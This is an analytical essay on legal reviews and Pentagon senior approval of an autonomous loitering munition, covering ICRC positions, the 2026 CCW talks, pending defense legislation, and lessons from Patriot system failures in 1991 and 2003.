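Cluster munitions scatter small bomblets, some of which fail to explode and later kill civilians who step on them or pick them up. Militaries could measure the failure rate, which was often several percent or more, but states still disagreed about whether the general rules already prohibited the weapons. In 2008 the Pentagon decided, as a matter of policy rather than law, to eventually stop using cluster munitions that left more than 1 percent of their bomblets unexploded, but it abandoned the deadline in 2017. Other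 states banned most cluster munitions among themselves by treaty. Since a measured failure rate did not settle the legal question, an upper limit calculated from 60 flights without a failure is unlikely to settle it either.

The word "foreseeable" is more useful to the analyst. Before she wrote her memo, the service could have said that nobody expected jamming and decoys to combine this way. Now the failure is listed in the service's own hazard log with a severity rating of catastrophic, so the service would struggle to call an out-of-area strike unforeseeable. A prediction can therefore change what a state has to consider before anyone has tested it. Unfortunately, this also gives worried program staff a reason not to write predictions down.

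The program can also influence the review by writing the description of expected use. If the munition's manual forbids launches within a kilometer of a village, such a launch is misuse, and the reviewer can largely disregard it. This is a legitimate way to make a weapon lawful, provided that troops can obey the restriction. "Do not use under jamming" does not meet that condition, because the enemy can start jamming after launch.

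### Whether unpredictability makes a weapon unlawful

A commander must direct each attack at a specific military objective and limit its effects. With an autonomous weapon, she must judge before launch whether every strike it might carry out, anywhere in its area while it is active, would meet these requirements. The ICRC believes she cannot make that judgment if the weapon prevents her from understanding, predicting or explaining its output, and it compares using such a weapon to "blind firing". The ICRC is especially worried about opaque machine learning, software that changes after an attack has begun, and swarms whose behavior engineers can describe only in probabilities.

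On this view, missing evidence counts against the weapon. If the developer cannot explain when the recognizer will accept a decoy, the reviewer does not know enough to approve the weapon, and the analyst does not have to prove that it will fail.

The United States and several of its allies think existing law is enough if states carry out careful reviews with good test data. In 2023 the United States joined Australia, Britain, Canada, Japan, Poland and South Korea in proposing draft articles on autonomous weapons that drew on existing law. It argues that the rules on attacks bind people, not machines. A commander who knows a munition's error rate can decide where to use it, as she does with artillery shells that may land more than 100 meters off target. She does not need to know how the recognizer works inside. Doctors prescribe some drugs without fully understanding how they work, because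 trials have shown how often they help and harm patients. If the law banned every weapon that nobody could fully explain, the commander might have to use one that is easy to explain but hits more civilians.

The comparison with drugs is a good one, but it depends on the trials. An enemy may watch a weapon's trials and change tactics in response, whereas most diseases do not adapt to a drug trial. The munition's 60 flights are also consistent with an error rate of up to 4.9 percent under jamming and among decoys, so they would be a weak basis for a commander's judgment.

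Other lawyers, including Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders, believe that reviews can handle learning systems if the reviews become functional and continuous. A traditional review examines a weapon that does not change and that leaves the choice of target to a commander. A munition that picks its own targets takes over part of that choice. In a functional review, lawyers would identify each legally regulated task that the weapon now performs, such as telling an armored vehicle from a truck, and ask for evidence that it performs the task well enough. They would repeat the review as the software changed.

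Everyone agrees that indiscriminate weapons are unlawful and that states should review new weapons, but these positions differ on what the reviewer has to establish.

The ICRC and the American manual differ first on how many circumstances a weapon must be able to handle. The ICRC says that users must be able to employ it lawfully in "all of the normal or expected circumstances". The American manual treats a weapon as illegal in itself when the law prohibits its use in every circumstance, so most weapons that are lawful only in some settings pass. Suppose the munition works well in an empty desert but strays near villages when the enemy jams it. An American reviewer could approve it and leave commanders to keep it away from villages. The ICRC would object if the service expected to use it near villages. A binding restriction to deserts might satisfy both on this point.

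The ICRC and the US Department of Defense also differ on whether a measured error rate can replace an explanation. The 2023 text of the Department's directive moves partway toward the ICRC's position by calling for appropriate technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". But the Department treats this as a design policy, while the ICRC treats understanding as a condition of lawful use. Experience could narrow the gap. The American position would look stronger if learned recognizers performed about as well in combat as their tests had suggested, and weaker if enemies kept finding failures that the testers had missed.

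Finally, they disagree about whether the review should cover judgments that commanders used to make. The Department says that legal issues about targeting generally do not determine whether a weapon is lawful, because they depend on the facts of a particular operation. The Lieber Institute's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual* (2023) reports that the Pentagon added a section on feasible precautions to verify that a target is military. That section is part of the manual's guidance on conducting attacks, not on reviewing weapons. But Copeland and his coauthors seem to be right that the review should cover these judgments, because once a munition loses its link, its recognizer does all the remaining verification. If the reviewer leaves that to the commander, and the commander assumes that the reviewer checked it, no lawyer will have examined the recognizer.

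### When software changes after the review

Suppose the enemy introduces a new decoy and the engineers retrain the munition's recognizer on 10,000 new images. The warhead and mission stay the same, so the service has to decide whether the munition needs another legal review.

Whether the retrained munition needs a new review depends on which rule the state applies. The 2006 guide covers any weapon that a state modifies after it has passed a review, so the munition would need a new one even though its function is the same. The ICRC's 2025 paper calls for a new review when a change in how the system works, for example through machine learning, affects how it selects or engages targets, which retraining almost certainly does. Under the Pentagon's autonomy directive, a modified weapon needs a new senior review (separate from the legal review) only if its algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets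 or expected countermeasures differ so substantially that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Neither the ICRC's paper nor the directive gives a way to measure the change.

A strict rule would be hard to follow in wartime. *Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) points out that the testing a review depends on can take longer than producing the weapon's next version. By the time the lawyers have approved version 4, the troops may want version 6. If the lawyers find a defect in version 4, the company may have to redo everything it has since built on that version.

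Wood and Hamilton propose that militaries place legal and operational advisers inside defense companies. The advisers would comment on designs during development, so that review would not start only at the end. Wood and Hamilton argue that this would speed up the legal review, the senior review and testing, because all three use much of the same evidence.

The proposal would help the analyst because a lawyer who heard about her prediction during design could ask for a timer while it was still cheap to add. But companies would choose when to consult the advisers, and a company that expected an awkward answer might not ask. An adviser who had helped shape a design might also be slow to find fault with it later. It would be safer if a lawyer who had not advised the company signed the final opinion and could see the questions the company had asked its adviser.

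For smaller updates, the lawyers and testers could agree in advance on what would trigger a new legal review. The Pentagon's testing manual already requires a set of test data that developers never see. Testers could run the old and new recognizers on this data. They would send the update back for legal review if the new recognizer accepted any civilian vehicle that the old one had rejected, or if the two gave different results on more than an agreed share of images. This check would take hours instead of months. It would miss changes in how the recognizer handles scenes that are not in the test data, so the lawyers would still need to review the whole system from time to time.

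### How little outsiders can see, and the treaty talks

Most states have given no public sign that they carry out reviews. By 2006, only Australia, Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway, Sweden and the United States had given the ICRC the documents that set up their procedures. France and Britain said they reviewed weapons under internal instructions, which they had not released. More than 160 states had joined the Protocol by then. The ICRC's *Review of new weapons*, an overview on its website, still describes only a few countries as having formal procedures. Some others may review their weapons in secret, which outsiders cannot check.

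Review procedures are also easier to find than results. Parties to the Protocol may ask one another how they conduct reviews, but governments rarely publish what their lawyers concluded about a particular weapon. An outside researcher who predicted a failure would probably never learn whether the lawyers had read her prediction, or why they approved the weapon anyway. Governments have an obvious reason for this secrecy, since an enemy could learn from a good review how to misdirect the munition. But they could still publish the questions their lawyers ask.

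The ICRC does not think national reviews are enough, partly because states disagree about what existing law requires. It wants a treaty that bans autonomous weapons whose effects nobody can sufficiently understand, predict and explain. The treaty would also ban autonomous weapons that target people, and limit where, when and for how long militaries could use others. The first ban would give predicted failures more weight, because a government could not approve a weapon that its engineers did not adequately understand.

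States have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block an agreement. In November 2026 they met in Geneva for a review conference, where they had before them a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By the middle of the week, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots had counted 98 states in favor of a binding instrument (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*).

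Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how the text was weakened over the final night. Around 2 a.m. on November 21, the draft still called for states to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and the drafters had removed them by 3:30. The final text commits states to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but doesn't settle what it will contain or whether it will be binding. Løvold, who favors a treaty, blames both Russia and the United States for weakening the text.

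The work will continue until 2028, and the expert group will recommend whether the result should be legally binding, according to the Japanese news report *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Willing states could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as others did with landmines and cluster munitions, but it would not bind countries that didn't join. The lawyers reviewing the munition have to apply existing law.

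### The reviewer's question

The lawyer assigned to the munition reads the file and writes to the testers:

> When an ordinary unit uses this munition as its manual directs, and the enemy jams the link and sets out decoys, how often will it select anything other than an armored vehicle inside the approved area? What might it hit instead? Which parts of your answer come from flights, which from simulation, and which from assumptions?

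She mentions the manual because the law concerns expected use, and the enemy because that use includes jamming and decoys. She asks what the munition might hit because a stray strike on a crowded road has very different legal consequences from one on an empty field. The last sentence is there because a reader could easily mistake the testers' "4.9 percent" for a measured error rate.

The testers can answer part of the question well. They saw no selections outside the area, and they have measured how fast the position error grows, so they can tell her whether the four-minute timer is short enough.

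But she has asked about more than the analyst predicted. A farmer's truck is civilian whether it is inside or outside the approved area, but the testers designed their flights around the boundary. They never put such a truck in the middle of the area to see whether the recognizer would mistake it for an armored vehicle, so she can learn almost nothing about that risk from the 60 successful flights.

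The timer helps her more than the flight results do. The law already dealt with weapons that escape their users' control in 1907, when states agreed that unanchored contact mines at sea must become harmless within an hour of leaving the control of whoever laid them. The ICRC now similarly recommends that autonomous weapons that users cannot switch off have a mechanism that destroys or neutralizes them, and a backup that deactivates them. The munition has a timer but no backup. Current American law doesn't require a backup, but she could reasonably recommend one.

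She asks the testers for more flights, this time with civilian vehicles inside the area. If the program will not wait, she can still conclude that the munition is not unlawful in itself, because a unit could use it lawfully against a tank column in an empty desert. She would then write an opinion advising commanders to launch it only where they have good reason to believe no civilians are present, to keep the timer on, and to send any retrained recognizer back to her. This advice binds no one until an authorized official turns it into an order, so she attaches her unanswered question to the opinion and sends both to the officials who will decide whether to field the munition.

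## The senior decision to develop, field or waive

The munition's file has now reached the three officials who can approve the weapon for fielding: the Under Secretary of Defense for Policy, the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment, and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The file records 60 flights that stayed in bounds and a timer that passed every bench run. It also includes a lawyer's question that the testers have not fully answered. Section 4 of the Department of Defense directive lists what the officials must verify but leaves them to judge how much evidence is enough.

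In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September. As of early December no new version appears to be public, so the 2023 text is still the one to apply.

### From plans to demonstrations

The officials must verify seven things before formal development and seven before fielding. The lists overlap, but not completely.

| Subject | Before development | Before fielding |
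|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | The design lets people exercise appropriate judgment over the use of force | Controls, doctrine and training have been shown to let them do so, and to use the weapon lawfully |
| Time and area | The design keeps engagements within the intended limits, or else ends them or asks the operator | No separate item |
| Risk to non-targets | The design and planned use account for it | No separate item |
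| Failures | The design minimizes their probability and consequences | Safeguards are in place, along with monitoring for later changes |
| Testing | Plans exist to establish reliability to a "sufficient standard" | Tests assess reliability under realistic conditions and have shown that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly |
| Operators | No separate item | Training is adequate, and trained operators can readily understand the controls |
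| AI ethics | Plans exist to follow the Pentagon's principles | The weapon's use of AI will follow them |
| Law | Preliminary legal review complete | Legal review complete |

Before development there is no weapon to test, so the officials work from designs and plans. The developer argues that the boundary check will work and the analyst argues that it won't, but neither has flight test results. By the fielding review, the developer has test results, while an outside critic may still have only an argument. Officials are therefore most likely to act on a grade 1 prediction at the development review, when changing the design also costs least.

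The development list has separate items for the permitted area and the risk to non-targets, the two subjects closest to the analyst's prediction. The fielding list has no separate item for either, so an official who followed only that list would not be prompted to check whether the munition had stayed inside its boundary. Officials can still raise both subjects before fielding, because the directive's general policy requires testing to give "sufficient confidence" that engagements stay within the intended area.

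The wording on test results is also loose. Before fielding, the officials must verify that testing assesses the weapon's performance under realistic conditions, including enemy action. A thorough test would satisfy the literal wording even if the weapon performed terribly. Presumably no official would approve such a weapon, but the officials decide what counts as passing.

The Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, whose office evaluates developmental testing for the risk of failures, votes only before development, when there are few or no results to evaluate. That office has a seat on the working group that supports the reviews before development and before fielding, as do DOT&E, the General Counsel and the Pentagon's chief AI officer. The group can point out a problem but cannot block the weapon. Its members must be government employees or active-duty service members, so an outside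 researcher would need one of them to raise her prediction.

A weapon that the Pentagon develops and then fields needs both approvals. One bought as a finished product would apparently need only the fielding approval, since the Pentagon has nothing to develop. In that case, the items on area and non-targets might never be checked separately. A prototype that enters operational use still needs the fielding review, because the directive's definition of fielding covers it.

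### How much confidence, and in what

"Sufficient confidence" does not specify what failure rate the weapon must stay below or how sure officials must be that it does. After the munition's 60 flights without a failure, an official could rely on the 4.9 percent limit or, at lower confidence, the 1.1 percent limit.

The phrase "acceptable levels" leaves room for judgment in a different way, because the directive weighs unintended engagements against the mission's objectives. It states that minimizing failures "does not mean achieving the lowest possible level of risk by never engaging targets".

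This gives a developer grounds to object to almost any safeguard that reduces hits. Suppose the engineers could set the munition's timer to two minutes instead of four. The position error would have half as long to grow, but the munition would miss every tank it would have found in the third or fourth minute. If those tanks accounted for 30 percent of its successful attacks under jamming, the developer could fairly say that the shorter timer undermines the mission. The directive does not specify how many lost hits are acceptable to avoid one wrong strike.

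DoD Directive 3000.09 ties the amount of proof required to the harm at stake. Before development, testing must be planned to a standard "consistent with the potential consequences of an unintended engagement". One way to apply this is to hold the expected number of deaths constant. If a stray munition would kill one person in a truck, officials might accept 60 flights without a failure. If it would hit a bus with 30 people aboard, the tolerable failure rate would be 30 times lower, and testers would need about 1,800 such flights. A smaller warhead could reduce the number of flights needed because it would put fewer people at risk.

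This helps a critic who cannot show that a failure is likely, because she can often show that it would be worse than the program assumed, and the officials should then want more evidence. However, the rule refers to the consequences of a single unintended engagement and omits the number of weapons. At the same failure rate, a service that uses 50,000 munitions should expect 100 times as many failures as one that uses 500.

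The directive requires the research and engineering office to oversee "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability" for autonomy in weapons. The directive contains no such thresholds, sets no deadline for them and does not require the office to publish them.

There are decent reasons not to set a single numerical limit for all autonomous weapons. A gun that protects a ship from missiles should not have the same limit as a munition that hunts vehicles near farms, and programs tend to do no better than the limit requires. Separate limits for each class of weapon would avoid the first problem. Even if those limits were secret, officials could use them to check that two similar programs had met the same standard. The Pentagon already sets numerical limits for nuclear accidents.

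### Exemptions

Some weapons are outside the directive altogether, including mines, cyber tools, unguided munitions and munitions that an operator steers by hand. Among those it does cover, four kinds don't need senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no mode in which they are intended to work autonomously
- operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks, and that engage only equipment
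- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed uncrewed vehicles or vessels, again by engaging only equipment
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-physical force against equipment, such as a jammer

The exemptions for defensive weapons have a practical basis. A sailor may have seconds to respond to a missile, militaries have decades of experience with guns that shoot missiles down, and the sailor can switch the gun off. But the "equipment" these weapons target can have people inside it, as the British Tornado shot down by a Patriot battery in 2003 did. A battery like that would probably be exempt today if it were defending an air base, either as a supervised defensive weapon or as a semi-autonomous one. So a failure that has killed people would not, by itself, require the three officials to review such a weapon. The weapon would still need testing and legal review, which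 the directive requires for semi-autonomous weapons too.

The exemptions depend on how the service intends to use the weapon. The directive calls for acquisition rules that make programs document why they are exempt, before development and again before fielding. A service that is unsure whether a weapon is exempt can ask the working group. Commanders need specific approval to use an exempt weapon in a way its exemption does not cover.

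Software that only advises a commander is harder to classify, because the directive applies only to weapon systems. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software which combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike should count as a weapon system in its own right. If the Pentagon agreed, a predicted failure in that software could reach senior review even if every missile involved was old and well understood.

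### The waiver

The Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review in cases of "urgent military need". Only the Vice Chairman and the three Under Secretaries involved in the reviews may request a waiver, so a service must persuade one of them to ask. The directive does not define urgent need, set an end date for the waiver or require a review once the need has passed.

A waiver removes the approvals and the lists of items to verify, so three people from outside the program no longer ask whether the tests were good enough. The program must still test the munition and have lawyers review it, because those requirements are in separate sections of the directive.

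Congress will at least hear about it, since the notification rule mentioned earlier is now law.

### What is known about past reviews

In 2019, seven years after the Pentagon issued the first version of the directive, officials said that no weapon had yet needed the review. They have said much less since. *Pentagon’s ‘Replicator’ gambit may speed decisions on lethal autonomy* (Bajak, 2023) covered a program to field thousands of cheap drones for a possible conflict with China. A Pentagon spokeswoman would not say whether the Department was formally assessing any fully autonomous lethal weapon. In June 2026, DefenseScoop (2026) still described the Pentagon as "largely unforthcoming" about how it had applied the directive.

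Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the review has ever stopped a weapon. The 2019 statement might mean that the military had no such weapons, or that programs had designed theirs to fit the exemptions. A review can also deter weapons without refusing any, if services don't submit those they expect it to reject. Outsiders can't check these explanations from public information, but Congress is in a better position because its fiscal 2025 defense act requires yearly reports on the approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapons.

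### The overdue revision

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on June 5, gave the Secretary of War 90 days, until September 3, to revise the directive and called for a review every year after that. Congress should learn of any new version even if the public doesn't, because a 2023 law requires the Pentagon to notify the defense committees within 30 days of changing the directive.

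There is no new text to compare, but the memorandum gives some idea of what the Pentagon has been told to write. It blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" and calls for "eliminating unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment". An official could easily count the senior review as one of those barriers. But the memorandum also calls for rigorous testing and for AI that is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable.

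Some of the memorandum's definitions are stricter than the 2023 directive. The directive calls only for AI to be robust "according to design requirements", while the memorandum defines robustness as maintaining a level of performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". It defines controllability as being able to monitor a system and take corrective action as needed, which nobody can do for a munition that has lost its radio link. If the Pentagon copied these definitions into the directive as requirements, the analyst would have a stronger case. But it could equally copy the language about barriers and leave out the definitions.

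Just Security argued in July that the directive's definitions need tightening but not an overhaul, a smaller change than CSIS wants. For predicted failures, I expect the fielding list to matter more than either set of definitions. Adding the permitted area and the risk to non-targets to that list would take two lines.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bills

Congress may also write the existing review process into law, so that the Pentagon could no longer drop it by reissuing a directive. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee included this requirement in its draft of the annual defense bill, finished on June 10. The draft also sets criteria for testing and makes DOT&E responsible for ensuring that weapons work as expected against adaptive enemies. Meanwhile, the administration had proposed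 cutting DOT&E's budget by two-thirds.

The committee urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and was not trying to keep these weapons out of the military. The Republican majority accepted language that came largely from Democrats. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that Senator Mark Kelly added a provision to keep humans in authority over lethal force.

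The draft is more specific than the directive about what human control requires. Systems would have to allow human supervision, include ways to intervene or end an attack, have fail-safe mechanisms that enable manual control, send their controllers adequate monitoring data, and keep records of how they selected targets. The munition would have trouble meeting several of these requirements. The timer ends an attack, but nobody can take manual control through a jammed link, and a record stored on the munition would probably be destroyed with it. To comply, the program would need either a link that is harder to jam or a lenient reading of the law.

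The draft would also flatly ban the use of autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. No such system has started a nuclear war, and the ban does not depend on tests of how likely that is. This is the clearest case here of lawmakers proposing to act on a predicted failure supported only by argument. They presumably do so because the consequences would be so bad.

The bill then ran into disputes that had little to do with autonomous weapons. *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill* (Lee, 2026) reports that Democrats blocked the Senate version on July 14 over the war in Iran. The vote was 50 to 46, short of the 60 needed to proceed. The House passed its own version on July 22 by 216 to 212, under a rule that attached a voter-identification bill that had stalled in the Senate. Trump had said he would sign no other legislation until Congress sent him that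 bill.

Neither version appears to have become law by early December. At the end of November, Pentagon officials were still planning for what to do if Congress did not pass the legislation they wanted for a new Autonomous Warfare Command. Until Congress writes the senior review into law, it is only Pentagon policy.

### Speed against caution

The Pentagon plans to have its new Autonomous Warfare Command working by October 1, 2027. The command's mission includes rapidly building cheap uncrewed weapons in large numbers, according to *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). Counter-drone work has a similar emphasis on speed. A task force spokesperson rejected "a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", according to *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026).

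The best argument for fielding the munition quickly is that delay also kills people. Troops without it may have to attack tanks from closer range, or use artillery that hits more civilians. The White House memorandum says competitors are already deploying autonomous technology with little regard for human oversight. This makes waiting riskier, but it doesn't make the munition more accurate, and a competitor with its own drones is likely to have jammers and decoys too.

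Rough numbers help with this choice. Suppose the flights that the lawyer asked for would take three weeks, and the munition would save two soldiers a month. Waiting would then lose about 1.4 lives. Suppose also that there is a one in ten chance that the recognizer often mistakes farm trucks for armored vehicles, that this flaw would kill 20 civilians before anyone noticed, and that the flights would reveal it. The flights would then save two lives on average, so the service should wait for them. If the chance of the flaw were one in 20, they would save only one, and the service should field the munition now. In peacetime, the number of lives lost by waiting is close to zero, so the flights are clearly worth doing. I made these numbers up, and the officials would have to make up some of theirs too, but writing them down would at least show what they disagree about.

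Supporters of faster fielding can also argue that engineers will correct a weapon's faults once it is in service. The directive provides for such corrections by requiring testers to show, before fielding, that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly. The argument is good for a drone that returns with its recordings, but much weaker for a munition that loses its link and then explodes on impact, because the unit that launched it may never learn what it hit.

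Senator Ruben Gallego made the case for caution that bears most directly on the revision in a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, written a week after Trump signed the memorandum. He warns that a hurried revision could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths, and asks whether the Pentagon has assessed the risk that adversaries will cause such incidents on purpose (Office of Senator Gallego, 2026). If an American weapon killed civilians in a country that hosts American forces, that country might close its bases or airspace to them, which could help an enemy more than saving a few tanks would.

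This changes how the officials should read a failure rate. The testers assumed that an enemy uses jammers and decoys to protect its vehicles, and that any stray munition is a side effect. An enemy who wants the munition to hit a village would place the decoys near the boundary, wait for a day when the road was busy, and have a camera ready. The officials would learn little about that attack from the average failure rate across all flights. The letter is itself a prediction and cites no case of an enemy doing this. But an enemy has an obvious motive to try, and the testers can try it first with only some plywood and a few more flights.

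Ramos (2026), in *We Shot the Wrong People*, argues from experience that machines cannot replace human judgment in close ground combat, though they may work in emptier settings such as the open ocean. In 2009 he was leading a platoon of Army Rangers in Afghanistan when radio intercepts, his snipers and his machine-gun team all seemed to confirm an enemy position. He authorized them to fire, and two Rangers were wounded.

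Ramos's story could also support the other side, since a person with good information and excellent troops still made the mistake. He accepts that software that flagged contradictions might have helped him. His distinction between settings seems more useful to the officials than a general verdict on humans or machines, because they can demand more evidence for weapons used in a town than for weapons used in an empty desert.

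### The decision on the munition

Suppose senior officials approved the munition for development before the analyst wrote her memo. They saw a design with a boundary check and a plan to test it, and nobody had asked what would happen if the position estimate was wrong. The fielding review is therefore the first time senior officials have seen her prediction.

The prediction is still at grade 1, but the officials can deal with it fairly quickly. They don't need to decide whether the analyst was right, because the timer protects against the failure either way. With the timer running, the limit on strays under jamming and among decoys is about one in 20,000, provided that the timer's failures are unrelated to the munition's. Even if the enemy jammed all 500 munitions, the chance of a stray would be at most about one in 40.

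The lawyer asked a harder question: how often would the recognizer mistake a civilian vehicle *inside* the area for an armored one? The testers have flown no trials of that, so they cannot set an upper limit below 100 percent on the error rate. The timer would not prevent this mistake, since the munition could make it in its first minute with the link working.

DOT&E's representative on the working group recommends 60 flights with farm trucks among the targets, including some in which the opposing team tries to lure the munition into hitting a truck. The Vice Chairman objects that an armored division could be using the munition in the meantime. The Under Secretary for Policy refuses to approve it for use around civilians on the present evidence, and under the directive a single refusal blocks approval.

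An approval can be limited, however, because commanders must use a weapon in ways consistent with its approval. The three officials therefore agree on a narrower approval that lets the service field the munition for use against armored formations in open country where the commander has good reason to believe no civilians are present. Operators may not switch off the timer. The service must turn the lawyer's advice into orders and training before the first unit receives a munition, because the officials must verify that doctrine and training allow lawful use. Use near towns must wait for the missing flights and another senior review.

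A regional commander who wants the munition for fighting around towns asks the Vice Chairman to request a waiver. The Deputy Secretary could grant it, since the directive lets him decide what counts as urgent. But he turns it down because there is no war and the flights would take only three weeks.

The restriction will work only as long as commanders know where the civilians are. A family may drive into an empty valley after the munition is in the air, and if the link is down, nobody can call it back. The officials accept this risk, much as they would for artillery. The service ships the first 50 munitions to a unit in the desert.

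## Warnings and incidents after fielding

The unit in the desert now has its munitions, and the analyst still has only an argument to support her prediction. To get the weapon changed now, she would have to persuade people who already rely on it. The US Army's Patriot air-defense system is a good guide to what that takes. Its failures led to deaths in 1991 and 2003, and each time someone had noticed part of the problem beforehand.

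### A clock error at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, near the end of the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 American soldiers. The Patriot battery guarding the air base there did not fire at the missile. GAO's *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992) traced the failure to how the battery's computer converted time.

Once a Patriot's radar had detected a missile, the computer predicted where the missile would appear next and processed only a small region around that point, called the range gate. The prediction depended on the missile's speed and the time, which the computer calculated by converting the clock's count of tenths of a second into seconds. But one tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, and the computer's 24-bit registers cut off the remaining digits. Each tick therefore lost about 0.000000095 seconds.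 Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million ticks, the loss added up to about 0.34 seconds, long enough for a Scud to travel a long way.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of the range gate (meters) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 |
| 48 | 0.1648 | 330 |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 |

GAO's distances imply a missile flying at about 2,000 meters a second. At the 3,750 miles an hour that GAO gives for a Scud, the last distance would be closer to 575 meters. Either shift was far too large for the system to track a Scud. Officials in the Patriot project office said that tracking became impossible once the gate had shifted by 50 percent, which happened after about 20 hours.

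Patriot's designers had expected it to face Soviet aircraft in Europe and to move every few hours. The batteries in Saudi Arabia stayed in one place, and the one at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours.

The project office had known about the drift for two weeks, since receiving Israeli data on February 11 that showed a 20 percent shift after eight hours. Nobody had reported a Patriot losing a Scud this way, but the shift grows in proportion to running time, so it would reach 50 percent after 20 hours. Army officials did not use the data to calculate a limit on running time. They thought the Israeli experience was unusual and assumed other crews did not run their systems for eight hours at a stretch.

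They corrected the software anyway and released the new version on February 16. On February 21 they told users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, but did not say how long that was. The new software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after the attack, because wartime transport took that long to arrange.

The Army acted on the warning, and its engineers had a fix ready in five days. It failed the crews during the ten days that the fix was in transit. Restarting a Patriot resets its clock and takes 60 to 90 seconds, so an order to restart every eight hours would have kept the error small. It is less certain that the battery would then have stopped the Scud, because scientists disputed after the war how many Scuds Patriots had destroyed.

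The Army could also have collected better data of its own. Patriots had no built-in recorders, and American commanders decided against attaching portable ones because they believed the recorders might shut the system down. Israeli commanders did attach them, and GAO mentions no shutdowns as a result. By acting on this predicted failure, the American commanders lost a chance to find evidence of another. They probably acted on it more readily because doing so required no work.

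### The Tornado and the F/A-18

In 2003 Patriot missile batteries fired at friendly aircraft. One battery shot down a Tornado over Kuwait on March 22, just after the jet had begun its descent toward its base. The battery's computer had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. When the crew sent the electronic challenge that a friendly aircraft's "identification friend or foe" (IFF) equipment should answer automatically, they got no reply and fired.

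*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the British inquiry, lists eight groups of contributory factors. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely in its power supply, and the cockpit gave no warning of it. The software's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered types from around the world, though the crew only needed to worry about Iraq's. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew knew little about what else was in the sky. Nobody had loaded the codes for a second, simpler IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used. The crew had about a minute to decide, and the Army had trained them to engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed.

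US Central Command, which ran the war, put the misidentification down to the aircraft's IFF and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules and had not been negligent, according to the American Forces Press Service's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). If the IFF was the cause, the remedy is a better warning light in the Tornado. But the British findings also point to faults in the Patriot's software, its crew's training and its rules for opening fire, which would need fixing too.

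Commanders acted at once after the Tornado's loss, but their precaution helped cause the next accident. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017), an Army psychologist who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, writes that batteries put their launchers on standby but left the computers in automatic mode. Nothing could fire until somebody returned a launcher to "ready", which gave commanders time for a second look. Less than two weeks later, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The officer directing the battalion ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. Because the computer was in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. With no missile to hit, the interceptor locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot.

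The Air Force then barred Patriot crews from firing without its permission, even in self-defense. Luckily, no more ballistic missiles came, but Hawley thinks the order effectively removed Patriot from the war, because a missile can hit before the crew gets permission to fire.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Secretary of Defense, looked at the wider causes. It judged Patriot's missile defense a substantial success because the system engaged all nine threatening missiles and none caused damage. But the crews followed a largely automatic procedure suited to heavy missile attacks, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties around them. The board estimated that, with about 60 batteries operating, there could have been millions of chances to misjudge a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

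The Patriot's rate of wrongful shots depends heavily on the denominator. If American Patriots had two million chances to fire wrongly, two wrongful shots is a rate of one in a million, which no affordable test could have ruled out. But they engaged only 11 targets, and two of those were friendly aircraft, a rate of 18 percent. A service that chooses its denominator only after an accident can make the same record look excellent or terrible.

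### What the Army knew before 2003

The Defense Science Board found that the poor performance of the IFF was "not exactly a surprise", because it had already shown up in many training exercises. The board was puzzled that the problem had never attracted enough support for a proper fix.

*Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007), a review of the Army's efforts to fit the weapon to its crews, found that Patriot's computer had already confused one kind of target with another in a series of operational tests. Software upgrades did not fully correct the problem, and the crews' training did not cover it. Developers assumed that operators would catch the computer's mistakes, but no one had tested whether they could. There were also anecdotes of near misses with friendly aircraft in 1991.

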